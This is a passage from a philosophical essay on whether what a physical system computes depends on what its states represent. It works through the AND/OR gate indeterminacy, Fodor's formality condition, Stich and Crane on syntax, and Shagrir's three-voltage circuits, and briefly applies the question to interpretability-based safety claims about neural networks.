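# Does what a system computes depend on what it represents? Semantic and non-semantic accounts of computation, and safety claims about neural networks

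## Which computation a physical system performs: the question and its terms

Concrete computation is computation carried out by physical systems such as calculators, laptops and, on many accounts in cognitive science, brains. The mathematical theory of computation studies abstract objects such as algorithms and Turing machines (idealized devices that read and write symbols on a tape), and mathematicians can prove theorems about them without much attention to hardware. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the theory doesn't cover how these objects relate to hardware, and philosophers have had to work that out separately. One stubborn question is what makes a physical system perform one computation rather than another, and whether the answer depends on what the system's states represent. Philosophers first argued about this in relation to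 minds and brains. It now matters for artificial neural networks too, because people who want to show that a network is safe often begin by saying what it computes.

A single electronic component is enough to raise the problem. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, or a high one, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is high when both inputs are high and low in every other case. This description is complete at the precision of an ordinary laboratory voltmeter. But to say what the gate computes, one has to assign the logical values 1 (true) and 0 (false) to the two voltage ranges, and this can be done in two ways.

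| Input voltages | Output voltage | High read as 1: AND | High read as 0: OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If we read high as 1, the gate has the truth table of AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we read high as 0, the same gate has the truth table of OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz had essentially this example in about 1950. Circuit designers deal with it by choosing a convention, positive or negative logic, and sticking to it. It is more troubling for a theory of computation, because the designer's choice, and nothing in the gate, seems to determine which function the gate computes.

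### Duals

The same thing happens with most other gates. Take any Boolean function *f*, that is, any function that takes 0s and 1s and returns a 0 or a 1. Reversing the labels turns every input *x* into not-*x*, and it reverses the output as well. The gate that computed *f* under the old labels therefore computes, under the new ones,

*g*(*x*, *y*) = not-*f*(not-*x*, not-*y*),

which logicians call the dual of *f*. If *f* is AND, then *g* is not-(not-*x* AND not-*y*), and that is just *x* OR *y*. Exclusive or, which gives 1 when the inputs differ, has as its dual the function that gives 1 when they agree.

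Some functions are their own duals, so the reversal doesn't change them. Four of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs are self-dual: *x*, *y*, not-*x* and not-*y*. There are only four because a self-dual function must give opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so its values for (0, 0) and (0, 1) determine its values for (1, 1) and (1, 0). Each of the four ignores one of its inputs, so the reversal changes every two-input function that depends on both.

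Self-dual functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows, with 16 out of 256 for three inputs and 256 out of 65,536 for four, but some are useful, such as the majority function of three inputs. A full adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry, has two self-dual outputs, so it adds correctly under either labelling. Fresco and colleagues also give a theorem that any circuit made entirely of self-dual components computes a self-dual function. The physical behaviour of such a circuit settles which function it computes, once we decide to treat the voltages as two-valued.

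All of this assumes that a voltage gets the same label on every wire. Without that assumption, what even a NOT gate computes depends on the labels. If we reverse them only at its output, the gate computes the function that returns its input unchanged. The assumption is natural for gates, whose outputs serve as inputs to other gates, but less obviously right for a system that takes in light and produces movement.

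### Three questions that are easy to run together

There are two questions about the nature of computation. The first is why a laptop computes and a stomach or a hurricane does not. The second is which computation a system performs, given that it computes, and when two systems perform the same one. Philosophers call the second problem individuation, and it is the relevant one for the gate, since hardly anyone doubts that logic gates compute. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, separates the two questions and points out that a philosopher can appeal to representation in answering one but not the other. Jerry Fodor, for example, had the slogan "no computation without representation", yet he sorted computations into kinds by their syntax, meaning the form of the symbols and not what they stand for. So even if computers must have representations, it doesn't follow that changing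 what they represent would change what they compute.

Implementation is the relation between an abstract description, such as a truth table, and the physical system that fits it. On the simplest account, a system implements an abstract machine if one can map its physical states onto the machine's states so that the physical transitions mirror the abstract ones. Most philosophers require more, for instance that the physical states cause one another in the right pattern and would have done so for other inputs, partly to block arguments that every object computes everything. The gate meets these stricter requirements for both of its truth tables, AND and OR, because it reliably produces the right output whatever voltages one applies. Meeting them therefore doesn't determine which of the two it computes. Shagrir infers that something besides implementation must determine what a system computes,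 since a system may implement several formal structures at once but typically computes only one of them in a given setting.

### Vehicles, contents and two mappings

Much of the vocabulary for describing what happens in the gate comes from *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, by the philosopher Frances Egan. A vehicle is the physical state or structure that plays the causal role, and it can be described without saying what it stands for. Its content is what it stands for, and this sets a condition under which the vehicle represents accurately.

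The vehicles in the gate are high voltage and low voltage. Each covers a range of physical states, so 1.1 volts and 1.4 volts are different physical states but the same vehicle. Egan calls the mapping from physical states to vehicles the realization function. Here it maps voltages from 1.0 to 1.5 volts to "high" and voltages from 0.2 to 0.7 volts to "low". The interpretation function then maps "high" to 1 and "low" to 0, or the other way round. A system computes a function when the states that map to the function's arguments cause the state that maps to its value. In Egan's example, being in the physical states that map to 2 and 3 causes an adder to go into the state that maps to 5.

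The numbers and truth values that the interpretation function assigns are mathematical content. They would be the same whether the adder was in a cash register or a guided missile. Cognitive content concerns the world outside the system, such as an edge in a visual scene or the angle of a joint. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, calls it specific content and gives the example of a gate connected to a robot arm, whose inputs represent pressure on the left and right sides of the arm's grasping surface. The gate in the table could be connected in the same way. If high voltage represents contact, the output is high when an object touches both sides, and AND is the natural description. If low voltage represents contact, the output is low when an object touches either side, and OR is more natural. In both cases a voltage can now misrepresent the world, as when a faulty sensor produces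 the voltage for contact while nothing is touching the arm. The value 1 cannot be wrong in that way, because it is not about the arm.

Shagrir counts a state as having content if it is about something. Content in this sense need not be mental. He allows that a laptop's states may get their content from designers and users, while a brain's states get theirs in some other way.

Philosophers also disagree about whether facts inside a system are enough to determine what it computes (narrow individuation) or facts about its surroundings count too (wide individuation). In *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker formulates the narrow view as the claim that what a system computes depends only on its physical structure, given the laws of nature. Suppose two identical gates sit on different boards, one where high voltage stands for 1 and one where low voltage does. The gates must compute the same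 thing under narrow individuation, but under wide individuation one may compute AND and the other OR.

Wide individuation need not involve content, since the surroundings that matter might just be the components that the gate drives. Content need not be wide either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Egan treats mathematical content as narrow because physical duplicates share it. The twin gates seem to be a difficult case for this claim, because nothing inside either gate makes high stand for 1.

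### Relabelling and regrouping

So far only the interpretation function has varied, but the realization function can vary too. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022) argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers had been treating two phenomena as one.

Relabelling indeterminacy arises when one grouping of physical states fits several functions, depending on which value we assign to each group. The standard example is the AND/OR gate, but it also occurs outside logic. If we read each number *x* in an adding device's inputs and output as 2 to the power *x*, the device multiplies. Instead of adding 1 and 2 to get 3, it multiplies 2 by 4 to get 8. Slide rules work this way. The user adds two lengths by laying one against the other, and can read the result as a product because the lengths are marked on a logarithmic scale.

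Regrouping indeterminacy arises when one physical system fits several functions because its states can be grouped in different ways. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device whose output voltage is the product of its two input voltages, where every input falls between 0 and 0.2 volts, between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.8 and 0.9. If each voltage counts as a separate state, the device multiplies. Suppose instead that all voltages above half a volt form one group and the rest form another. Two inputs from the highest range give at least 0.64 volts, and any other pair gives at most 0.45, so the output is in the upper group only when both inputs are. If the upper group stands for 1 and the lower for 0, this function is AND. Relabelling can't turn multiplication into AND, because multiplication here has a continuous range of values and AND has only two. But each function can be relabelled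 to give another. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition (for voltages above zero), and swapping the truth values turns AND into OR, so the device fits at least four functions.

Regrouping a device's physical states can change which computation it performs even when the level of detail stays the same. Shagrir describes a circuit with three voltage ranges that counts as an AND gate if the middle range is grouped with the low one, and as an OR gate if it is grouped with the high one.

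The two indeterminacies can come apart. A system that computes a self-dual function is safe from relabelling and may still be open to regrouping. An ordinary shop-bought gate might have only one sensible grouping and still be open to relabelling. Exclusive or and OR are a useful check, because no reversal of truth values leads from one to the other, so a system that fits both must do so under different groupings. (In the literature relabelling goes under the name "interpretative indeterminacy", and regrouping under "functional" or "abstract indeterminacy".)

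A remedy for one of these indeterminacies may not resolve the other. One reply to the AND/OR gate is that the labels are only notation, and that the gate performs one computation, which people write down in two ways. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst, who both defend non-semantic accounts, take roughly this line. They accept that content may be needed to say which logical function a gate has, but deny that its logical function is part of its computational identity. Fresco and colleagues object that, on Dewhurst's version, some AND-gates and some OR-gates compute the same function, which they find implausible. Someone who thinks the labels are only notation will probably accept that result. Regrouping is harder to dismiss, because two groupings of the same voltages can yield different patterns of cause and effect. Shagrir notes that dropping the interpretation function from the theory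 does not remove this indeterminacy.

How much indeterminacy there is depends on which facts can settle what a system computes. It is hard to deny that a complete description of a gate's physical behaviour does not settle whether to label it AND or OR. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, define indeterminacy more strongly. On their definition, a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions, and there is no fact of the matter about which of them it actually computes. Getting from the weaker claim to the stronger one requires showing that nothing outside the physical description settles the question, whether the system's purpose, its surroundings or the content of its states. David Chalmers, who explains computation in terms of implementation, accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and sees no need to pick one of them. Fresco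 and colleagues do not regard the indeterminacy as a problem, and speculate that brains exploit it by using one neural structure for several tasks.

### Why it matters for claims about neural networks

Suppose an engineer examines a language model and finds a unit whose activation is high only when two earlier units are both highly active. This is a finding about vehicles. The engineer then treats high activation as 1 and low activation as 0, and writes that the unit computes AND. In a safety report, the finding becomes the claim that the model detects requests that name a dangerous pathogen and ask for laboratory instructions. This claim attributes cognitive content to the model, and it could be false even if the engineer measured every activation correctly.

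The makers of the computer fixed how to read an activation's bits as a number, but that number does not determine whether high activation marks the presence of something or its absence. The choice between AND and OR therefore arises again at the level of the network.

If what a network computes depends on what it represents, nobody can fully check even the engineer's simple claim about AND without some account of what the activations represent, and there is no agreed theory of that. If it doesn't, much safety work could rely on patterns of cause and effect alone.

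On the semantic view, which Shagrir defends, what a system computes depends on what it represents, because content is part of what makes a computation the one it is. Egan accepts this only for mathematical content. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she describes content about the world as a gloss, an informal characterization that theorists add for their own purposes. Gualtiero Piccinini, the best-known proponent of the mechanistic account, holds that what a system computes depends on how the parts of a mechanism process their vehicles and on what those parts are for. All of that can be specified without assigning the vehicles any content, mathematical or cognitive.

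## Fodor: computation as the processing of representations

Jerry Fodor came to computation through psychology, by asking what minds must be like if cognitive psychologists' explanations are roughly true. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he answered that people think in an inner system of symbols, often called Mentalese, which has a grammar and meanings as a spoken language does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he argued that we have good reason to believe in such a language because the best available theories posit it. Those theories were also computational, and Fodor wrote "no representations, no computations", a line Shagrir quotes from the book, because he held that a computation needs representations to work on.

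### From explanation to symbols

Psychological explanations refer to what people think about. Smith carries an umbrella because the sky is cloudy, but the clouds affect what he does only because he sees them and comes to expect rain. Fodor developed this point in "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology" (1980, reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, 1981). Mental states can differ in attitude, as thinking that Marvin is melancholy differs from hoping or doubting it, and in content, as thinking that Marvin is melancholy differs from thinking that Sam is. Fodor therefore treats a mental state as a relation, such as believing or hoping, between a person and a representation with a certain content.

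How the person represents the thing also matters. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. This wish explains his courtship if he thinks of her as Jocasta, but if he thought of her as his mother, we would expect him to behave very differently. Fodor concludes that the two thoughts must involve different internal representations, since otherwise it is hard to see how they could have different effects.

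The slogan "no computation without representation" comes at the end of a related argument. Fodor (1981), in *O Problema Mente-Corpo*, the Portuguese translation of an article he wrote for *Scientific American*, defends functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. But a mousetrap can be defined that way too, so causes and effects alone don't explain why beliefs can be true or false. Symbols can also be true or false, and Fodor proposes that there are mental symbols and that a belief gets its content from the symbol it involves. Computers are a good model for this because they manipulate symbols. He describes a computation as a causal chain in which each link is an operation on semantically interpreted formulas (formulas that mean something). Anyone who treats the nervous system as a computer then has to ask what code it uses and what the symbols in that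 code mean.

The slogan follows almost immediately from that description, because the description already includes the word "interpreted". Someone who doubts that computation requires content will reject the description, and Fodor gives an alternative in the same article. He explains that the states of a Turing machine's program are defined by the symbols on the tape, a few elementary operations and the program's other states. This definition doesn't require the symbols to stand for anything. So the article gives a reason to think that a computing system with beliefs must have representations, but the need for content seems to come from the beliefs, and the article doesn't show that a device that shuffles meaningless marks is not computing.

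The slogan lets Fodor separate things that compute from things that don't. He denied that the solar system is a computational system, even though one can describe the planets as computing solutions to equations of motion. Shagrir quotes Tim Crane's explanation that the solar system, unlike an adding machine, does not contain or process representations.

### The formality condition

In *Methodological Solipsism* Fodor says that computational processes are both symbolic and formal. They are symbolic because they operate on representations, and formal because they apply to representations because of their form, regardless of what the representations mean or refer to and whether they are true. Fodor calls the second requirement the formality condition. He admits that he can't define it fully, because nobody has a complete list of semantic properties, so he uses the metaphor that formal operations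 respond to the shapes of symbols. Syntactic operations are his main example, but rotating a mental image would also be a formal operation, even if images have no grammar.

A simple inference shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose a machine scans strings of marks, and whenever it finds a left bracket, a string, "&", another string and a right bracket, it copies the first string onto a new line. Given "(P & Q)", it writes "P". Given "((P & R) & Q)", it writes "(P & R)", which requires counting brackets to find the correct "&". Its scanner needs to distinguish only a few shapes.

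Suppose "P" means that it is raining, "Q" means that the shop is shut, and "&" means "and". The machine has then gone from "it is raining and the shop is shut" to "it is raining". The first sentence is true only when P and Q are both true, so whenever it is true, the second is true as well. This holds whatever P and Q mean, so the rule never takes the machine from a truth to a falsehood, even though nothing in the machine responds to truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* credits John Haugeland with a well-known summary of this idea, that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself.

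This guarantee depends on what "&" means, however. If we read it as "or", the machine goes from "P or Q" to "P", which takes it from a truth to a falsehood when only Q is true. Under this reading the step preserves falsity, since if "P or Q" is false then so is P. The same exchange of "and" for "or" turned the AND gate into an OR gate, and again the machine's behavior doesn't change. Its physical workings determine which string follows which, but whether it is making a valid inference also depends on an interpretation of the strings.

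Fodor's examples are machines whose symbols fail to connect with the world. Terry Winograd wrote a program that moved imaginary blocks on command, reported where they were and discussed what it was doing in something like English. The programmer had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, so in Fodor's terms all its beliefs were false, but this made no difference to how the program ran. Fodor also imagines a machine that answers a question about baseball by printing "Robin Roberts won 28". A programmer may take this as a statement about the pitcher Robin Roberts, but that is "no business of the machine's", and its computations would be the same without that interpretation.

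Fodor thinks that psychologists should study mental processes in the same way, and calls this methodological solipsism. On this view, a person's surroundings affect these processes only through the senses. He argues for this partly by comparing two instructions, "if P is the case, do this" and "if you believe that P is the case, do this". What counts as obeying them differs, because someone might believe P when it is false. But there is no separate method for trying to obey the first, because a person can only find out as best they can whether P is the case and then act on what they believe.

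Fodor recognizes that the condition restricts what computational psychology can cover. It can't cover knowledge, because nobody can know something false, and so whether a person knows something depends partly on whether it is true. It can't cover seeing either, because one can't see what isn't there.

### Does content also sort computations?

Shagrir reads Fodor's slogan as concerning only whether a system computes, not which computation it performs. Shagrir cites work from 1994 in which Fodor sorts computations by syntax. The baseball example also fits this reading well, because if the programmer's interpretation has no effect on the machine's computations, changing the interpretation should not change them.

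Some evidence points the other way. *Methodological Solipsism* begins by treating content as part of what distinguishes one mental state from another, and later allows that representations affect behaviour "in virtue of their content". Fodor reconciles this with the formality condition by claiming that two representations differ in content only if they also differ in form. If that were always true, sorting by form would draw every distinction that sorting by content draws, and it would hardly matter whether we said form or content did the individuating.

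But Fodor himself found exceptions. If Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", they think the same words, but Sam's thought is about Sam and Misha's is about Misha, so one can be true while the other is false. We want to count the two thoughts as the same state when we explain why both men go to bed, but as different states when we say which of them is right. Fodor recommends keeping both ways of classifying thoughts and using the formal one to explain behaviour. Content then seems to matter only to whether a system computes at all, since it must have representations to do so, while the form of those representations determines what it computes.

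On this reading, the twin gates on different boards perform the same computation, provided that their voltages stand for something. Shagrir leaves open whether an account can consistently require content but no particular content, though there is no obvious contradiction in doing so. Similarly, a parcel needs an address to be delivered, but the postage may depend only on its weight.

The need for content is harder to see. Schweizer, a philosopher at Edinburgh, argues that if symbols take part in computation only as formal elements, their supposed content is gratuitous. Fodor's answer is that psychological laws and the mechanisms behind them need different vocabularies. A law connecting the belief that it will rain with carrying umbrellas would have to mention rain, but a description of the mechanism need mention only the forms of symbols. This is a reasonable defence of content in psychology,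 but it doesn't explain why a device with no psychology should need content to compute.

Fodor's later theory of content separated meaning further from form. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, discuss his attempt in *The Elm and the Expert* to combine the computational model with the view that content consists entirely of causal or lawful relations between brain states and the world. On this view, meaning depends on things outside the head, while the forms that drive the computation are inside it. Brook and Stainton don't think the project fails, and suggest that some of the problems Fodor saw in it were not problems.

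Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist and Fodor's frequent ally, also held that computation works on states with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physical computation, both men also required that the symbols combine as words do in a sentence, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts, and that the processing respect those meanings. In 1988 they used this requirement to argue against neural networks as models of thought. If a network's representations combine in this way, they argued, the network merely implements a classical symbol system, and if they don't, it is not a plausible model of higher cognition. Some opponents denied that thought is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Others replied that a network could implement a symbol system and still explain things that the symbolic description leaves out. The requirement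 is too strong for a general account of computation, because the mathematical theory of computation places no such restriction on symbols.

### Stich: syntax without content

If mental representations have their effects only through their form, psychology might keep the form and drop the content. Stephen Stich proposed this in 1983 and called it the syntactic theory of the mind. Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought: No Syntax Without Semantics*, sets out the theory in order to attack it. Stich agreed with Fodor that there are sentences in the head, but he argued that ordinary talk of what people believe depends too much on context to be useful in a science, because the standards for counting two beliefs as the same shift from one conversation to another.

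A theorist who follows Stich specifies a set of abstract syntactic objects, built from a few primitive ones by rules, and maps the brain states that cause behaviour onto them. The theorist then states the laws of psychology as relations between these objects, without mentioning meaning. Suppose Alf eats an egg because he believes that eggs are wholesome, believes that this is an egg, and wants to eat wholesome things. In Stich's version, Alf is in two "B-states" and one "D-state", which are roughly analogous to beliefs and a desire. Each state maps onto a formula, and the formulas for the two B-states share a part. The theory gives this part no meaning, although we might be tempted to translate it as "egg". Stich doesn't use the word "computation" here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia treats his theory as implying a syntactic account of it.

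Crane asks which properties of a brain state are the syntactic ones. Being identifiable without mentioning meaning isn't enough to make a property syntactic, since a brain state's chemical properties can be identified that way too. Fodor can answer that the syntactic properties are the ones that explain how states with content lead to inferences and to intentional action. Stich can't give this answer, and Crane thinks each of Stich's alternatives fails.

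Stich might model the B-states and D-states on the pattern of beliefs and desires, then discard the contents. But he would still need to say which pieces of behaviour are of the same kind. I can greet a friend by waving, by saying "hi" or by punching him playfully on the arm. These movements have little in common physically. Crane, like Fodor and Pylyshyn, holds that they are all greetings because states that share some of their content cause them.

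Stich might instead ignore beliefs and desires and define his syntactic types by whatever causal roles the brain turns out to have. Crane replies that we could describe a railway in the same way, calling an engine with at least one carriage a "well-formed train" and treating the timetable as a set of rules. The 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street would then be defined entirely by its place in the system, just as Stich's types would be. Nobody thinks that the railway has a syntax, so a causal role in a rule-governed system can't be enough to give something a syntax.

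### Testing the objection

The point about greetings is a serious problem for Stich's larger ambition, which is to explain the same actions as ordinary psychology, but better. To do that, he has to say what makes them the same actions, and Crane reports that Stich left the vocabulary for this to future work. He could settle for the smaller project of explaining bodily movements.

The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a more general objection to Crane, Dale Jacquette and Thomas Bontly: it is difficult to say what makes something a primitive syntactic type without first relying on its meaning. This matters more for computation, and here the case is weaker. In the string machine, two marks of slightly different sizes are both instances of "&" if the scanner responds to them in the same way. In the logic gate, 1.1 volts and 1.4 volts are both "high" if the next component treats them alike. These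 groupings depend on how parts of the device respond to one another. Nobody needs to know what the marks or voltages stand for in order to find them. (It doesn't follow that there is always exactly one such grouping, and the circuit with three voltage ranges is a reason for caution.)

Crane could answer that trains fall into types in the same way. They do, so having states that can be sorted by their causal roles is not enough to make a system a computer. But this point is about which systems compute. One could accept it and still hold that causal roles determine which computation a computer performs. On the reading above, Fodor combines these two views.

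Crane's own conclusion is also narrower than the claims others use it to support. He argues that if there is a language of thought, it must have meanings as well as grammar. He grants that one can invent shapes with rules for combining them and call the rules a syntax, but he considers this trivial because the rules are mere stipulation until somebody uses the system. That may be right for a theory of the mind, but the "trivial" case is ordinary for a theory of computation. A Turing machine can work on any strings of marks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that computers can process plain sequences of letters without any language-like structure. The objection is therefore compatible with a non-semantic account that drops the comparison with language, as Piccinini's does.

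### Duplicates in different surroundings

Some philosophers agree that content determines which computation a system performs but disagree about which kind of content does so. The standard test is a pair of physical duplicates, A and B. A lives among water, and a symbol in A's head becomes active when A sees water, thinks about it or plans to use it. B lives among twater, a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. B has a physically identical symbol that becomes active around twater. A's symbol seems to stand for water and B's for twater.

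Externalists, among them Tyler Burge, conclude that A and B are in different computational states, because their symbols refer to different things. This is a form of wide individuation. Internalists such as Gabriel Segal say that the states are the same. They individuate them by narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system, so duplicates must share it. One might suppose, for instance, that both symbols stand for any clear liquid that people can drink. (Egan is an internalist of a different sort, since the only content she uses is mathematical.)

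The example can't settle the matter alone, because even if A's symbol refers to water and B's does not, their computations differ only if reference helps to individuate computations, which is the point in dispute. Fodor considered a similar pair in 1980, with the second planet called Yon, and was willing to put both thinkers in the same state for the purposes of computational psychology. Segal would give the same verdict as Fodor, but on the grounds that the symbols have the same narrow content, where Fodor relies on their having the same form.

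Burge's case rests more on how psychologists work. Shagrir reports that Burge argued that theories of vision individuate states partly by what they represent in the perceiver's surroundings. But Burge has also written, of one particular process, that "here we have computation without representation", so Shagrir doesn't count him as holding that content individuates every computation. Burge seems to think that content individuates computations that operate on cognitive representations, but need not individuate others.

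Fodor had a practical argument against a psychology that seeks laws relating thoughts to the things they are about. Psychologists would have to describe those things in terms suitable for scientific laws, such as "NaCl" rather than "what Granny likes with her herring". They would then have to wait for chemistry, and eventually all the other sciences, to supply those terms. The argument seems to rule out too much. David Marr's theory of vision, which Shagrir discusses, relates states of the visual system to physical edges, such as the boundaries of objects, and nobody had to finish the chemistry of those objects first.

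Narrow content cannot distinguish the twin gates, because they must share it. If the content of a gate's voltages is to distinguish them, it must depend on the system around the gate or on the world outside that system.

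## Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla: content decides which function is computed

Fodor thought that a computer must have representations, but that their form alone determines what it computes. Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla each argue that content also helps determine this. Their arguments differ, and Rescorla thinks the claim is true only of some computations.

Shagrir's argument is the most developed. An early version appears in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), and in his 2022 book he calls it the master argument. It concerns automata, which are abstract machines with a set of possible states and rules for moving between them. Logic gates are among the simplest parts from which one can build them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

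1. Some physical systems implement several automata at once, in the same physical properties.
2. When we say what such a system computes, we may count only one of these automata, and which one we count may vary with the context.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context, and nothing inside the system can do so.
4. What determines it, at least in part, is the content of the system's states.

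Shagrir concludes that content is part of what individuates computations.

### A circuit with three voltages

The AND/OR gate illustrates the first premise, but one can dismiss it by treating AND and OR as two notations for one computation. Shagrir's main example is harder to dismiss. It is a circuit with two inputs and one output, where every wire carries a low voltage (1–2 volts), a medium one (3–4 volts) or a high one (5–6 volts). (His book uses wider ranges, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact voltages.) The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover all the cases.

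| Input voltages | Output voltage | Medium grouped with high: OR | Medium grouped with low: AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| medium, medium | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| medium, high | medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If we group medium with high, everything from 3 volts upwards counts as 1, and the circuit computes OR. If we group medium with low, only 5–6 volts counts as 1, and the circuit computes AND.

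Both groupings count 1 to 2 volts as 0 and 5 to 6 volts as 1. They differ only in whether the medium range counts as 0 or 1. An engineer who adopts positive logic, which reads higher voltages as 1, still has to decide where the higher voltages begin.

We can also give the medium range its own value, say ½. The circuit then computes a third function, which returns the inputs' shared value if they match and ½ otherwise.

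All three descriptions meet the usual conditions on implementation. Within each grouping a given voltage always has the same value, and the groups of voltages cause one another in the right pattern. Shagrir claims only that some systems implement more than one automaton. This is much weaker than the claim associated with Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost every physical system implements every automaton. Critics object that the Putnam-Searle claim relies on arbitrary ways of lumping physical states together, whereas Shagrir's groupings are ones that an engineer might use.

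Larger machines can have the same feature. Shagrir describes a second circuit, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and medium otherwise. It computes exclusive or when medium is grouped with low, and OR when medium is grouped with high. An AND gate and an exclusive-or gate that share their inputs make a simple adder for two binary digits, with the AND gate supplying the carry. Together, then, the two circuits form an adder under one grouping and a pair of OR gates under the other.

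Suppose both inputs are high. The first circuit gives a high output and the second a medium one. If medium is grouped with low, these outputs are 1 and 0, and since "10" is binary for two, the device has correctly added 1 and 1. If medium is grouped with high, the outputs are 1 and 1, which is right for two OR gates but wrong for addition. Shagrir cites a proof by Fresco and colleagues that such differences are extremely unlikely to cancel out in circuits with five or more such gates.

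Another of his circuits computes AND under both groupings. Its output is low if either input is low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. When both inputs are medium, the circuit takes 0 and 0 to 0 under one grouping, but 1 and 1 to 1 under the other. So even when we know a device computes AND, we may not know which row of the truth table its inputs and output match.

### Why only one automaton should count

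The second premise is about how people classify computers. Suppose I add numbers with the device made from the two circuits, and you do the same with a device that implements the adder but not the pair of OR gates. Shagrir thinks we should say that our devices perform the same computation, whatever else mine implements. If I later use mine for a task that calls for two OR gates, we should no longer say that they are performing the same computation, although nothing inside mine has changed.

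Shagrir considers an objection to the claim that something has to select the automaton. A piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature, and we can classify them together on that basis without a further fact that singles out temperature from their other properties. He replies that implementation is like temperature, because any two systems that implement an adder belong together as implementers of an adder. But he thinks computation is different, because we may classify my device as a pair of OR gates while it still implements an adder.

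This reply depends on the second premise. Chalmers accepts that one system can perform several computations, and he could say that my device goes on adding while I use it for something else, just as a hammer is still a hammer while it holds a door open. On this view, the new use changes only which computation interests us. Shagrir argues against this view from scientific practice. He thinks that scientists who classify and explain computing systems usually consider the automaton relevant to the task and ignore the others.

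If the second premise is right, the third follows fairly easily. The voltages in my device implement both automata, so they can't determine which one counts as the device's computation.

### How content selects an automaton

Suppose the three-voltage circuit belongs to a sensor, where low and medium voltages stand for apples and high voltages stand for oranges. Shagrir would then group medium with low and say that the circuit computes AND. If we move the sensor to surroundings where medium voltages stand for oranges instead, he would say that the circuit computes OR.

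The computation here depends on which voltages stand for the same thing. If low and medium stood for green and high stood for red, the grouping would be the same as with apples and oranges, and so would the computation. Shagrir places his view between Burge's and Egan's. He agrees with Egan that giving new content to the same vehicles does not change the computation, but he thinks content helps determine what the vehicles are.

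This lets him accept much of Fodor's formality condition. If we change what the voltages stand for, the circuit behaves exactly as before. In Fodor's baseball example, the symbols stay the same while their meaning changes. But Shagrir argues that a change in meaning can also change which physical states count as the same symbol.

The contents of the inputs and outputs are usually enough to select an automaton. When they fit two automata equally well, Shagrir looks at the contents of the internal states. An internal state counts as one state if it has a single content, and as two if two of its substates have different contents. In some of these cases, the internal states may have no content. Shagrir says in a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) that it is then "truly" indeterminate what the system computes.

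### Sprevak's gate and Shagrir's two arms

Sprevak's 2010 argument uses the simpler AND/OR gate. Dewhurst explains that Sprevak was defining and examining what he called the received view, that a physical process must have representational content to count as a computation. For a state to have content, Sprevak requires only that it be about something or refer to it, and no one with a mind has to be involved.

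The argument from the gate is that the voltages alone don't determine whether it computes AND or OR, but what they represent can. This argument doesn't require an unusual circuit, but it relies more heavily than Shagrir's on the claim that AND and OR are different computations, which Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo deny.

Dewhurst also concludes that anyone who wants an objective account of computation should reject the received view. This will seem urgent to someone who thinks content depends on an observer, since on the received view computation would then depend on one too. Shagrir is less worried, because he thinks scientists can discover what a system computes even if computation is not objective in the strongest sense.

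In his comment on Egan, Shagrir argues that content also matters to explanation, using the example of the robot arm with pressure sensors on its left and right sides. He imagines two such arms, whose movements depend on identical gates. Each gate gives a low output only when both inputs are low.

In the first arm, high voltages represent pressure, so a high output represents pressure on at least one side, and Shagrir says we would explain the arm's movement by OR. In the second arm, low voltages represent pressure, so a low output represents pressure on both sides, and we would explain the movement by AND rather than OR. We might imagine the first arm drawing back when anything touches it, and the second lifting an object once it has a grip on both sides.

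Egan can dismiss strange interpretations of a system because they explain nothing. Shagrir argues that she can't dismiss the AND or OR interpretation this way, since each explains the movement of one of the arms. The gate is the same in both cases, so he locates the difference outside it, in what the voltages represent.

The rule that worked for apples and oranges is not enough for the arms, however. In each arm one voltage represents pressure and the other represents its absence, so the grouping is the same. If only sameness and difference of content mattered, the two gates would perform the same computation. To get OR for one arm and AND for the other, we also need the natural assumption that the presence of pressure counts as 1. But we could instead say that the first arm stays still when the left side is clear *and* the right side is clear. This describes what its voltages represent just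 as accurately, and it makes the gate an AND gate. So content seems better at determining how to group voltages than at determining which group to call 1.

### Computing as modelling

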